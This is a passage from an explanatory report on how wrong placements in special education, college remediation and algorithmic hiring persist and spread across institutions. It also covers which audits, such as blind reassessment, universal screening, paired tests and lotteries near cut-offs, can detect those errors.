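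The result also depends on the factor of 0.7, which means that even the most able student gets the easiest item right only 67% of the time, so each answer gives the tutor very little information. With a factor of 2, the threshold would be about 0.107 instead of 0.040, and the simulated gap at a 5% error rate was only 0.013. The result also changed when Kamalov and colleagues replaced the tutor's simple method of estimating ability with a neural network. The affected students still received lower estimates and easier items, but no gap in ability appeared until the error rate reached about 15%. The evidence is therefore much stronger for damage to the records than for damage to learning.

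Kamalov and colleagues also describe their main setting, an error rate of 5%, as just above the threshold in one passage and just below it in another. Whether it is above or below depends on the version of the model. Their formula puts the threshold at 5.7% without the factor of 0.7 and at 4.0% with it, and they report that in the fuller simulation ability does not collapse until the error rate reaches about 8.2%.

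The 5% figure comes from a small test. Kamalov and colleagues wrote 40 correct answers to short science and mathematics questions, then rewrote each one with errors typical of second-language writers without changing the content. They asked three small open-weight language models to grade both versions and to ignore grammar. Qwen2.5-7B rejected two of the 40 rewritten answers after accepting the originals, and the other two models rejected none. Two rejections in 40 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 17%, a range that extends above and below every version of the threshold.

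Some evidence suggested that the bias went beyond those two answers. All three models tended to be less confident about the rewritten version, and Qwen2.5-7B was less confident for 95% of the answers. A small loss of confidence may not change the grade on a clearly correct answer, but it could on a borderline one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Kamalov and colleagues did not test the larger models that a company might now use in a tutoring product.

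### Why repeated reviews may not find the mistake

Schools often rely on later reviews to correct a bad placement. These reviews work better when reviewers have evidence unaffected by the placement.

The earlier screening test flagged 180 people for support, 90 of whom did not need it. The school could place all 180 and then review each of them several times. If each review is 90% accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to earlier ones, the first review leaves about 9 of the 90 false placements in the track and the second leaves about 1.

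Suppose the reviewers rely on classwork from the support track, teachers' reports and the software's own estimates. The track has covered less material, the teachers know which students were placed in it, and the software has offered mostly easy work, so many of the 90 misplaced students will seem to belong there. If each review catches only 30% of the remaining false placements, 63 are left after the first, 44 after the second and 31 after the third.

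Even that may be too hopeful, because the remaining mistakes may not all be equally easy to find. Perhaps 30 of the 90 people have a clue in their records, such as an old test result, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The other 60 have records that seem to fit the label completely. The first review would again catch 27 people, or 30%, but later reviews would find almost nobody.

| Reviews completed | Independent evidence, 90% caught each time | Evidence shaped by the placement, 30% caught each time | Evidence shaped by the placement, only 30 mistakes visible |
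|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 9 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 1 | 44 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 60 |

If each review also wrongly removes 10% of the people who do need support, about 66 of those 90 remain after three reviews. With independent evidence, fewer than 1 in 700 of the people still in the track are there by mistake. With the 30% reviews, nearly a third are there by mistake, or 31 of 97. In both cases, each person's file would show three reviews that reached the same conclusion.

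American law requires a review at least every three years for a child in special education, so three reviews at that minimum rate take nine years. Software could repeat the check every night, but if it used the same records each time, hundreds of confirmations would provide little more evidence than one. In the last column of the table, the school could keep reviewing the 60 people this way until they left without discovering that they had never needed the track.

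## What changes when many decisions rely on the same label or the same model?

If a school keeps misjudging a child, the colleges, employers and public agencies that make their own decisions later may notice the mistake, as happened when the Social Security Administration refused Daniel Hoffman's payments. They are less likely to notice it if they rely on the school's label or on records that the placement shaped. They are also less likely to notice it if they all use the same model, because a person whom the model misjudges will get the same result everywhere.

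### Labels that become inputs

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes an algorithm in American health care that selected patients for high-risk care programmes by predicting their future needs from their past health costs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. If two equally sick patients had past costs of $10,000 and $7,000 and the cut-off was $8,000, the first would get the extra care and the second would not, because the second had received too little care before.

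College placement can repeat earlier decisions in a similar way. The New York models used high-school grades and whether a student had an ordinary diploma or an equivalency certificate. If an earlier misplacement led a student to leave school without a diploma, it would affect these inputs, even though the models did not include a special education label.

It is harder to find out whether later scores use disability labels, because vendors often keep their models secret. Purdue University's Course Signals, which began in 2007, used an unpublished formula to turn each student's grades, academic history, demographic data and online activity into a red, yellow or green warning.

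In *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education*, Dutta (2026) proposes a "Student Digital Twin", a constantly updated model of a university student's academic performance, behaviour, finances, career interests and readiness for work. Advisers would use it to simulate what might happen if the student repeated a course or changed major. Employers could receive a related record of verified skills.

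Suppose a university wrongly places a student in remedial mathematics. The student's twin would then contain the remedial course, a slower path to the degree, fewer credits, a higher predicted risk of dropping out and a shorter list of suitable majors. An adviser would see five pieces of evidence that seemed to agree, although the one wrong placement had caused them all. Deleting the remedial course from the twin would leave the other four in place.

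Dutta recognises some of these dangers, including self-fulfilling predictions, and warns that a twin that steered some groups of students away from demanding subjects would be "algorithmic tracking with a friendlier interface". Dutta recommends collecting only necessary data, with consent, but sets no expiry date for old entries.

Reusing records can also help students. Georgia State University checks more than 40,000 undergraduates against about 800 risk factors every day, and its alerts have led to more than 250,000 meetings with advisers. The university reports higher graduation rates and much narrower gaps between groups. It also hired more advisers and gave small grants to students with unpaid bills, and Dutta thinks these measures mattered more than the model. Most of the evidence comes from the university itself and does not show what caused the improvements.

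### Is it wrong to act on the effects of an earlier wrong?

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) that a decision-maker who uses such records can share responsibility for an injustice that someone else began. She gives the example of Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because the state distributed money unjustly and left her with a poor school. An employer who rejects her did not cause the injustice, but extends the harm by taking its effects as a reason to treat her worse. Hellman calls this compounding the injustice.

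Hellman distinguishes two ways injustice affects data. It can make the data wrong, as when biased managers give good employees poor reviews, or it can cause a real disadvantage that the data accurately describe. Better measurement solves only the first problem, because a child who learned less in a bad class will score low even on an accurate test.

Changing the inputs may not help either. In another of Hellman's examples, Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him. A lender stops using salary and has a model find other predictors, such as credit history, health and marital status, but the same discrimination has probably damaged all three.

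Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, and other reasons can outweigh it. In schools, the principle may help only students just below the cutoff. It covers injustice but not bad luck, although Hellman leaves open whether it should extend to bad luck too. The Mexican American children whom California tested in English would have a strong claim under it, while a child who made a few unlucky guesses on a good test might have none.

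The main objection, made by Eidelson (2021) in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, is that an employer who needs skilled workers would want the same skills even if schools were perfectly just, so the employer is not making use of the injustice. Eidelson imagines a state that denies early release to prisoners whose personality tests show a tendency to violence. Some of them would have passed if they had not been abused as children, but the state considers only how dangerous they are now. Eidelson thinks it owes them what it owes other prisoners who are equally dangerous, equally responsible for their situation and equally badly off.

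Eidelson argues that selection by merit is troubling mainly because it preserves inequality between groups, which reinforces stereotypes and cuts people off from opportunities. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen instead proposes a duty not to cause further harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. Hellman replied to Eidelson that they may simply have different intuitions.

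The difference matters when a misplaced student belongs to no disadvantaged group. Eidelson's main argument gives a college little reason to make allowances for this student, but Hellman's and Lippert-Rasmussen's arguments give it one if the misplacement was unjust. None of the three arguments requires the college to admit someone who cannot do the work, but all of them give it a reason to check whether it needs the criterion that excludes the student.

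### How a fair decision can pass on an earlier error

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma for transfers between jobs. The rule applied equally to Black and white workers, but the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the jobs, and requiring it excluded many capable Black workers, partly because of discrimination in schools. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) uses the case to introduce three definitions.

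Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats people with the same record differently because of their group. Total discrimination is the difference in outcomes between equally qualified people from different groups. Systemic discrimination is the part of that difference that comes from earlier decisions made elsewhere that changed people's records or skills.

Suppose two groups each contain 100 students who are equally capable of college mathematics. Their school puts 80 from group A into algebra but only 60 from group B. Later, a college admits 90% of applicants who took algebra and 20% of those who did not, regardless of group.

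| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable students | 100 | 100 |
| Took algebra | 80 | 60 |
| Admitted with algebra | 72 | 54 |
| Admitted without algebra | 4 | 8 |
| Total admitted | 76 | 62 |

Capable students from group B are 14 percentage points less likely to get into the college, even though it treats equal records equally. The school's gap in algebra placement was 20 points, and the college passed on 70% of it because algebra raised the chance of admission by 70 points. The college does not discriminate directly, so an investigator who compared applicants with the same courses would find nothing wrong.

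Now suppose the college suspects a problem and admits 30% of the group B applicants who lack algebra. It admits 66 students from group B, still 10 fewer than from group A, but the same investigator would now report discrimination in favour of group B. Under the definitions above, the total gap of 10 points is 14 points of systemic discrimination against group B minus 4 points of direct discrimination in its favour.

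The result depends on what counts as equally qualified. Comparing students with similar college records leaves out the school's error, while comparing students who had similar ability before the algebra decision includes it. Researchers who disagree about controlling for test scores in special education face a similar choice.

*Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas, 2023) reports that Bohren and colleagues tested this idea by asking 208 hiring managers to rate invented résumés from 1 to 10. One set had distinctively white names. A second had distinctively Black names and similar work experience. A third had Black names and the weaker experience that Black applicants would have after facing the discrimination measured in an earlier study. The second set's ratings differed only slightly from the first's, possibly by chance. The third set's were about a fifth of a standard deviation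 lower than the first's. Most of the gap therefore came from the earlier discrimination, even though the researchers had told the managers about it.

Another experiment suggests why telling people was not enough. Bohren and colleagues randomly divided workers into two groups and gave recommenders a measure of each worker's performance that was biased by group. Evaluators saw only the recommenders' assessments. Everyone knew about the bias and had a financial reason to correct for it. The recommenders removed some of it, but the evaluators made no significant further correction. A warning attached to an old label may therefore do little once someone else has used the label to make a recommendation.

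The published version, *Systemic Discrimination* (2025), reports a field experiment in which the harm accumulated over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, who then had fewer chances to gain the experience that employers later valued highly.

### Five evaluators or one

An error can also spread without a shared label if many institutions use the same model. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to five places, and each place wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the five places make their mistakes independently, on average one person will be rejected by all five. If they all use one model and so make the same mistakes, 10,000 people will be.

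| Wrong rejections per person | Five independent evaluators | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 32,805 | 0 |
| 2 | 7,290 | 0 |
| 3 | 810 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 |

Both systems make 50,000 wrong rejections. Under the shared model more people suffer none, but 10,000 are shut out completely.

Real evaluators are rarely independent, since they often read the same records. Suppose 5% of qualified people have a wrong label, and each of five evaluators rejects 90% of that group and a little under 6% of the other qualified people. Each evaluator still wrongly rejects 10% overall, but all five now reject about 2,950 of every 100,000 qualified people. Using five different models does little to protect someone if all five use the same wrong label.

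*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected for jobs and later learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Kleinberg and Raghavan wrote in 2021 that shared algorithms might leave some applicants "locked out of the market", though they reported this as a common concern without endorsing it. Creel, Hellman, Bommasani, Toups and others have since developed the concern into the leading objection to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models.

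### What happened when employers shared a vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real decisions, covering about 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that asked applicants to play online games and compared how they played with how at least 50 current employees in the job did. Its models recommended against 42% of applications on average, which usually meant rejection. Pymetrics kept the results of the games for 330 days and reused them for any new application, so one bad session could count against a person for most of a year.

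Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each model had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, compared with about 1 in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rejection rate for each position and also found that more people were rejected for every position they applied to than chance would produce.

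Bommasani and colleagues then looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of total rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess of total rejections at pymetrics may come from centralised screening. But the experimenters had designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even separate, accurate evaluators would all reject some of the same weak applicants. Their study had no measure of applicants' quality, so we cannot tell from it how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

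Companies that used the same vendor did not always use the same model. Only 42 models served more than one company, and few people applied to two companies that shared a model. When pymetrics ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. Under more realistic assumptions about where people apply, an applicant would need 25 applications to cut the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

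Language models may produce a similar overlap even when employers choose different ones. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any of 20 firms, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings were random and independent, and 75% if every firm used the same ranking. Choosing models from one company, or only the newest models, raised the rate somewhat. Here too, some of the overlap may reflect real agreement about weak applicants.

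Hiring also differs from placement because employers have vacancies to fill. If five firms want the same few people, most of them must look further down the list, which is one reason *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* focuses on who finally gets a job. Colleges don't have to look further down the list, because they can place every student below a cut-off in remedial courses. The New York colleges used different cut-offs, which gave some students a second chance at another college. A single statewide model would be more consistent but would remove that chance.

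### When a shared model is better

A shared model may make far fewer mistakes than the people or tests it replaces. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of qualified people instead of 10%. Of the 100,000 applicants, 98,000 would never be wrongly rejected, compared with 59,049 under the independent evaluators, and total wrong rejections would fall from 50,000 to 10,000. However, 2,000 people would still be shut out everywhere, compared with one under the independent evaluators. Through greater accuracy alone, the shared model could match that only if it were almost perfect. But if the separate evaluators all rely on the same wrong labels and the shared model does not, the shared model would also leave fewer people shut out everywhere, 2,000 instead of about 2,950.

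Some evidence supports the gain in accuracy. The New York algorithm predicted success better than the old test. Hellman cites a bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which machine predictions improved on judges' decisions and reduced racial disparities. Results in hiring are mixed. Bommasani and colleagues mention studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and another in which people who used such recommendations discriminated more than those who decided alone.

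A vendor can also correct a shared model once for all its users, while correcting five separate evaluators means finding and fixing five sets of mistakes. But someone has to notice the error first, and disagreement between evaluators makes errors easier to notice. In the table above, the independent evaluators wrongly rejected 40,951 people at least once, and all but one of them also had an acceptance to point to, while none of the 10,000 people whom the shared model rejected did.

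Correcting the model also does not correct past decisions based on it. Because a model like those at pymetrics gives the same result for the same data, a vendor that kept its records could run the corrected version on past cases and list the people whose results changed. It would then have to inform every school or employer that had used the old scores. A student who missed algebra because of an old score would still have to learn it.

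## Which audits can show that the first placement was wrong?

A vendor can rerun a corrected model on past cases only after someone discovers that the old model was wrong. The most common kind of audit is unlikely to reveal the error, because it compares how often a system selects people from different groups and does not check whether individual decisions were right. New York City requires this kind of audit for hiring software.

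### What New York City's hiring audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers in the city that use software to score or select people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

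*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main calculation with an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. Dividing the women's rate of 40% by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio of 0.8. This resembles the risk ratio in special education, except that it compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and requires no action when the ratio is low.

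The impact ratio would be the same if the software had advanced the wrong 50 men and the wrong 40 women. If half of each group could do the job, software that decided by coin toss would advance about 50 men and 50 women, for an impact ratio of about 1.0, and would get about half of its decisions wrong. Gerchick and colleagues found that some published audits came close to this, because auditors who had no real applicants' results generated the scores with a random-number function.

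When software gives candidates a score, the auditor must compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. For example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women might score above the median, while the top 20 scores belong to 18 men and 2 women. The audit ratio would be 1.0, but an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would select women at a ninth of the rate for men.

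Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first sixteen months. Of the 116 audits, just over half reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software in the earlier example had also judged 25 women whose sex was not recorded. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 40 out of 125 to 65 out of 125, and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% could have been. An employer may also rely on an audit of data pooled from other companies, which may include few or none of its own applicants.

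Few employers publish an audit. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its software. An employer that gives the score no more weight than an interview can conclude that the law does not apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

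In December 2025 the New York State comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department received very few complaints and had not checked whether its system was capturing them. Complaints are a poor way to find sorting errors anyway, since rejected applicants rarely see the records of the people the software preferred.

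The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and more accurate ones, but the audits will still measure selection rates.

### Blind reassessment of a random sample

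The most direct way to find misplaced people is to reassess a random sample of everyone the system sorted. The sample must include people the system did not flag, because anyone it missed is among them. The new assessors should not know the original decision or rely on records that the placement has influenced.

The screening test described earlier flagged 180 of 1,000 people, 90 of them wrongly, and missed 10 who needed support. Reassessing 100 of the flagged people would find about 50 false placements. The 10 missed people are among the 820 the test did not flag, so reassessing 100 of the 820 would find about one of them, with a 27% chance of finding none.

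Those figures are based on a reassessment that is always right. If it is right 90% of the time, it will identify about 11 of the 100 unflagged people as missed placements, and about 10 of those identifications will be wrong. An auditor who knows the error rate can subtract the expected errors. But with a sample of 100, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, much larger than the true missed-placement rate of 1.2%. A useful estimate needs a much larger sample, a much more accurate reassessment, or both.

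Auditors can save effort by concentrating on people who were nearly flagged. If there were 100 such people and they included eight of the ten missed placements, reassessing all 100 would find those eight. The sample must still include some other people, because a biased test can give someone who needs help a score far from the cut-off. Cost is also an obstacle, since 100 full special education evaluations would cost $250,000 to $400,000 by Kozleski's estimate for California.

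The reassessment also has to happen soon after the placement. Like the girl in the earlier reading example, a child who has been taught less for several years may come to fit a label that was wrong at first.

New York could have run an audit like this in Hoffman's time at no extra cost. The city was already retesting about 500 CRMD pupils a year, but teachers chose which ones. If the city had drawn the 500 at random, it could have estimated, to within about 4 percentage points, the share of all CRMD pupils who would score above the cut-off. The audit would have revealed false placements but missed children in regular classes who needed support.

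### Testing everyone instead of waiting for referrals

Many children are never assessed because no parent or teacher asks for it. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied a large Florida district that stopped relying on referrals for its gifted programme. Although a gifted class is not a support track, leaving out a qualified child is a similar mistake to overlooking a child who needs support.

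Children in the district needed an IQ of at least 130 to qualify for the gifted programme, or 116 if they were learning English or received free or reduced-price lunches. Few of these disadvantaged children entered, despite the lower threshold. Black and Hispanic children made up 60% of the district's students but 28% of its gifted third-graders. In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a non-verbal test that took less than an hour. Children who scored high enough then took the same full IQ test as before, and the entry thresholds did not change.

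| | Third-graders in 2004–05, before screening | Third-graders in 2006–07, after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Had taken an IQ test | 16% | 24% |
| Identified as gifted, all children | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Identified as gifted, disadvantaged children | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Identified as gifted, other children | 5.1% | 6.6% |

After adjusting for the existing trend, Card and Giuliano found that the odds of entering the programme rose by 174% for disadvantaged children, 118% for Hispanic children and 74% for Black children. The 12% rise for white children could have been due to chance. The adjusted figures imply that the old system would have overlooked almost three in five of the disadvantaged children identified after 2005. These overlooked children had about the same IQ scores as the disadvantaged children whom parents and teachers would have referred anyway, but lower marks on state tests, so teachers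 and parents had apparently been judging ability by schoolwork.

The gains depended on the testing. The district cut its funding for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010, and by 2011 the share of third-graders identified as gifted had returned to its earlier level.

Screening did not remove every barrier. After it began, 6.4% of disadvantaged children had an IQ score above their threshold, but the district identified only 4.3% as gifted. For other children, the figures were 7.7% and 6.6%. Parents' and teachers' opinions still influenced the final decision, which may explain part of the difference, though some children's eligibility for the lower threshold also changed between grades.

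A district could screen every child for reading difficulties in the same way. This would find children who needed support but were not placed in the support track, except those who did well on the short test by luck. It would not find children placed there by mistake unless the district also retested those already in the track, and each round of screening would wrongly flag some more children.

### Changing something that should not matter

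An audit can also check whether a decision depends on a detail that should have no effect on it. Month of birth is such a detail in the diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Where children must turn five before 1 September to start school, a child born on 31 August becomes the youngest in the class, while a child born a day later waits a year and becomes the oldest in the class below. The two children are equally likely to have ADHD, so they should be equally likely to be diagnosed with it.

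*ADHD overdiagnosis and the role of patient gender among Iranian psychiatrists* summarises two American studies that link ADHD diagnosis to a child's age within the class. In 2010 Elder found that the youngest children in a class were 1.6 times as likely to have a diagnosis as the oldest. Layton and colleagues used a large insurance database for 2007–2015 and found more diagnoses and more treatment among children born in August than among those born in September. *Overdiagnosis of mental disorders in children and adolescents (in developed countries)* notes that Elder found the effect in states with different school entry dates, which suggests that the cause is a child's age relative to classmates and not the season of birth.

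Newer work mostly agrees. All twelve studies of relative age in *Individual child factors affecting the diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)*, from nine countries, found more diagnoses among the youngest children. In *Association of Relative Age in the School Year*, which followed about a million children, the youngest quarter of a school year received new diagnoses at a rate 36% higher than the oldest quarter. But two Danish studies listed in *Systematic review and meta-analysis*, each of more than 400,000 children, found no effect. The pattern could be hidden in Denmark because parents delay immature children's start at school, or Danish doctors may rely less on comparing children with their classmates.

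Suppose 80 of every 1,000 August-born children have a diagnosis, compared with 50 of every 1,000 September-born children. If the true rate is the same in both groups, at least 30 of these 2,000 children have the wrong result. A true rate of 50 would mean 30 false diagnoses among the August-born, and a true rate of 80 would mean 30 missed ones among the September-born. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities or identify the 30 children. *Overdiagnosis of mental disorders* quotes an estimate that 1.1 million American children had an inappropriate diagnosis because of their relative immaturity. The estimate assumes that the whole gap consists of false diagnoses, with none missed among older classmates.

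Comparing birth months at each stage of a decision can show where the error occurs. In *Relative Age Effect in Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, teachers suspected ADHD in 28.6% of the youngest children (born in September) and 9.3% of the oldest (born in October). Parents' suspicions showed no significant pattern by birth month. Teachers see a child beside older classmates every day, which may be why they mistake immaturity for a disorder.

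A school district could run this check on an AI system's flags using only birth dates and a list of flagged students. It would need about 1,050 children in each birth month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 5% and 8%. The test works better for labels of lasting disorders than for short-term help. A child eleven months younger than a classmate may well need extra reading lessons this year, so more flags among younger children would not necessarily be mistakes.

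Auditors can also create the irrelevant difference themselves. They might run 1,000 student files through placement software twice, changing only the student's name or rewriting the student's essay in another dialect. If 30 students are placed in a different track the second time, one of the two recommendations for each of them must be worse than the other, unless both tracks would serve the student equally well. The study of language models as school counsellors used a similar method. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, auditors should also run the unaltered files more than once.

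*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to audit individual hiring decisions. It recommends that a person review every flagged case, since a faulty detector could harm the candidates it is meant to protect. It also requires that race, sex and similar information be kept out of the software that scores candidates, even though the auditor needs that information.

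A paired test finds an error only if the error depends on the altered detail. Changing Hoffman's name would not have exposed his misplacement, because he would have scored 74 under any name. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) explains that traditional paired tests measured differences in treatment, not accuracy, partly because researchers could not know how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Paired tests measure accuracy when the auditor already knows the right answer. Kamalov and colleagues, for example, gave language models correct answers rewritten with the language errors of second-language writers, so every rejection was a mistake.

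### Comparing strict and lenient evaluators

If a district assigns each new case to whichever psychologist is free, all its psychologists should see similar children. Suppose one finds a disability in 30 of 100 children and another in 50 of 100. If the two groups contain the same number of children with disabilities, at least 20 of the 200 decisions are wrong. As with the birth-month test, these totals don't show whether the strict psychologist missed children or the lenient one labelled too many.

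The true rate can sometimes be estimated if a later result shows who was right. Economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull developed a method for this in bail decisions, where a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. In 2021 they showed how to apply it to algorithms. The same reasoning works for college placement, where only students who enter a college-level course can pass it.

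Suppose three advisers see similar students from group A and admit 50%, 70% and 90% of them to college-level mathematics. Of those admitted, 70%, 66% and 62% pass. The pass rate falls by 4 points for each 20-point rise in the admission rate, so an adviser who admitted everyone would see about 60% pass. The same advisers admit 30%, 50% and 70% of group B, and 64%, 60% and 56% of those admitted pass, so about 50% would pass if everyone were admitted. These estimates give the following record for the middle adviser.

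| Per 100 students | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would pass the course | 60 | 50 |
| Admitted by the adviser | 70 | 50 |
| Admitted and passed | 46 | 30 |
| Would have passed but were refused | 14 | 20 |
| Admitted but did not pass | 24 | 20 |
| Share of capable students admitted | 77% | 60% |

Students in group B are 17 percentage points less likely to be admitted than equally capable students outside it. This gap is part of the unwarranted disparity that Bergman and colleagues measured at one New York college, where random assignment reduced their need to extrapolate. Extrapolation is riskier when even the most lenient adviser admits far fewer than all students, because the pass rate might not keep falling at the same pace as more students are admitted.

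The method also fails if cases are not shared out evenly, for example when experienced psychologists get the hardest ones. It also needs many cases per evaluator, because if two equally strict psychologists each see 20 children and label 40% on average, their labelling rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time by chance. The lenient advisers must differ from the strict ones only in how much risk they accept. If they are also worse at recognising capable students, the pass rates will be misleading.

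### When nobody agrees on the right answer

A college eventually sees whether the students it admits pass. No comparable outcome confirms a learning disability, which evaluators infer from test scores, schoolwork and their own judgement, under criteria that vary between districts. If a blind reassessment disagrees with the original label, the second evaluator may be the one who is wrong.

Even a high rate of agreement can mislead. Two evaluators who each labelled 10% of children at random would agree on 82% of them, mostly that a child had no disability. If they instead agree on 94%, their agreement is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect, since (94 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) is 0.67. But each evaluator would still not label three of every ten children whom the other labels.

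If two evaluators disagree about 60 of 1,000 children, at least 60 of their 2,000 decisions are wrong under any single definition of the disability. There may be any number of other errors among the children they agree on, because both evaluators can make the same mistake. Two psychologists who gave Hoffman the same spoken test would probably both have wrongly classified him as retarded.

An audit can also check decisions against the institution's own standard. Card and Giuliano could count the children who met the district's IQ threshold without having to define giftedness. New York's board failed to give Hoffman the re-evaluation its psychologist had asked for, and an auditor could have found that omission in his file without knowing his true ability.

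| Design | False placements | Missed placements | What it can establish without an agreed true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing selection rates | No | No | Whether groups have different rates |
| Blind reassessment of flagged people | Yes | No | How often a second assessor disagrees with the placement |
| Blind reassessment of a random sample of everyone | Yes | Yes, but each costs many checks | How often a second assessor disagrees, in both directions |
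| Universal screening | Only if it retests people already in the track | Yes | How many people meet the stated standard without a referral |
| Comparing birth months | Only as a total of both errors | Only as a total of both errors | The minimum number of inconsistent labels |
| Paired cases | Only where the altered detail matters | Only where the altered detail matters | Which files get a different result |
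| Comparing evaluators | Yes, as a rate, if later results are available | Yes, as a rate, if later results are available | The minimum number of errors between evaluators |

Even when a child's label is correct, another track might serve the child better. An auditor can find out only by following similar children through different tracks.

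## Which audits can show that the error lasted or grew?

### A lottery for students near the cut-off

The most reliable way to follow similar children through different tracks is to assign the tracks by lottery. A school doesn't have to do this for every pupil. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) analyses a design in which people with clearly high or low scores are placed by score and only those in the middle enter a lottery. It cites a study of college aid in Nebraska in which the top-ranked students received aid, the bottom-ranked did not, and chance decided for the rest.

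Suppose a school sends pupils who score below 75 to a support class and the rest to a regular class. It could assign pupils with scores from 70 to 79 to one of the two classes by lottery and place everyone else as before. Each term it would record the same outcomes for both lottery groups, such as credits earned and whether a pupil has finished algebra. How the gap between the groups changes from term to term then shows whether the harm is fading, persisting or growing.

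Some parents will get their child's placement changed, so the school must keep a record of each pupil's score, lottery result and actual class. It should still compare pupils by lottery result, because comparing them by actual class would concentrate the children of the most determined parents in one group.

If one group leaves a study more often than the other, later comparisons of the people who remain can be wrong. Kopko and colleagues limited this problem in the college trial by using transcripts from the whole State University of New York system, so students who moved to another of its colleges stayed in the data. The trial still lost track of students who moved to a private college or another state.

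A trial also loses its comparison group if everyone eventually gets the same treatment. *The Impacts of Reading Recovery at Scale* (Sirinides, Gray and May, 2018) reports a trial of Reading Recovery, which gives struggling first-graders daily one-to-one lessons. Researchers randomly assigned thousands of children to start in either the first or the second half of the year. The early starters were ahead by about 0.9 standard deviations, a very large effect. The trial earned the Education Department's top rating for evidence because few children dropped out of it. But by the end of the year the other half had received the lessons too, so the trial could not show what happened to the gains afterwards.

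### Comparing neighbours on either side of the line

Schools that will not hold a lottery often already have something close to one, because with a cut-off of 75, a student who scores 74 differs little from one who scores 75. A regression discontinuity study uses this similarity. The researcher plots an outcome against the original score, fits one line to the students below the cut-off and another to those above it, and measures the vertical gap between the lines at the cut-off. Repeating this for the same students every year shows whether the gap shrinks, stays the same or widens.

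Suppose 45% of students just above the cut-off finish algebra and 42% of those just below it do. If the cut-off changed the class of only 60% of students, because parents and teachers overruled the rest, the effect of the class is the 3-point gap divided by 0.6, or 5 points. In later years the researcher should still divide by the original 60%, because students move between classes and dividing by the current difference in placement would inflate the effect of the first class.

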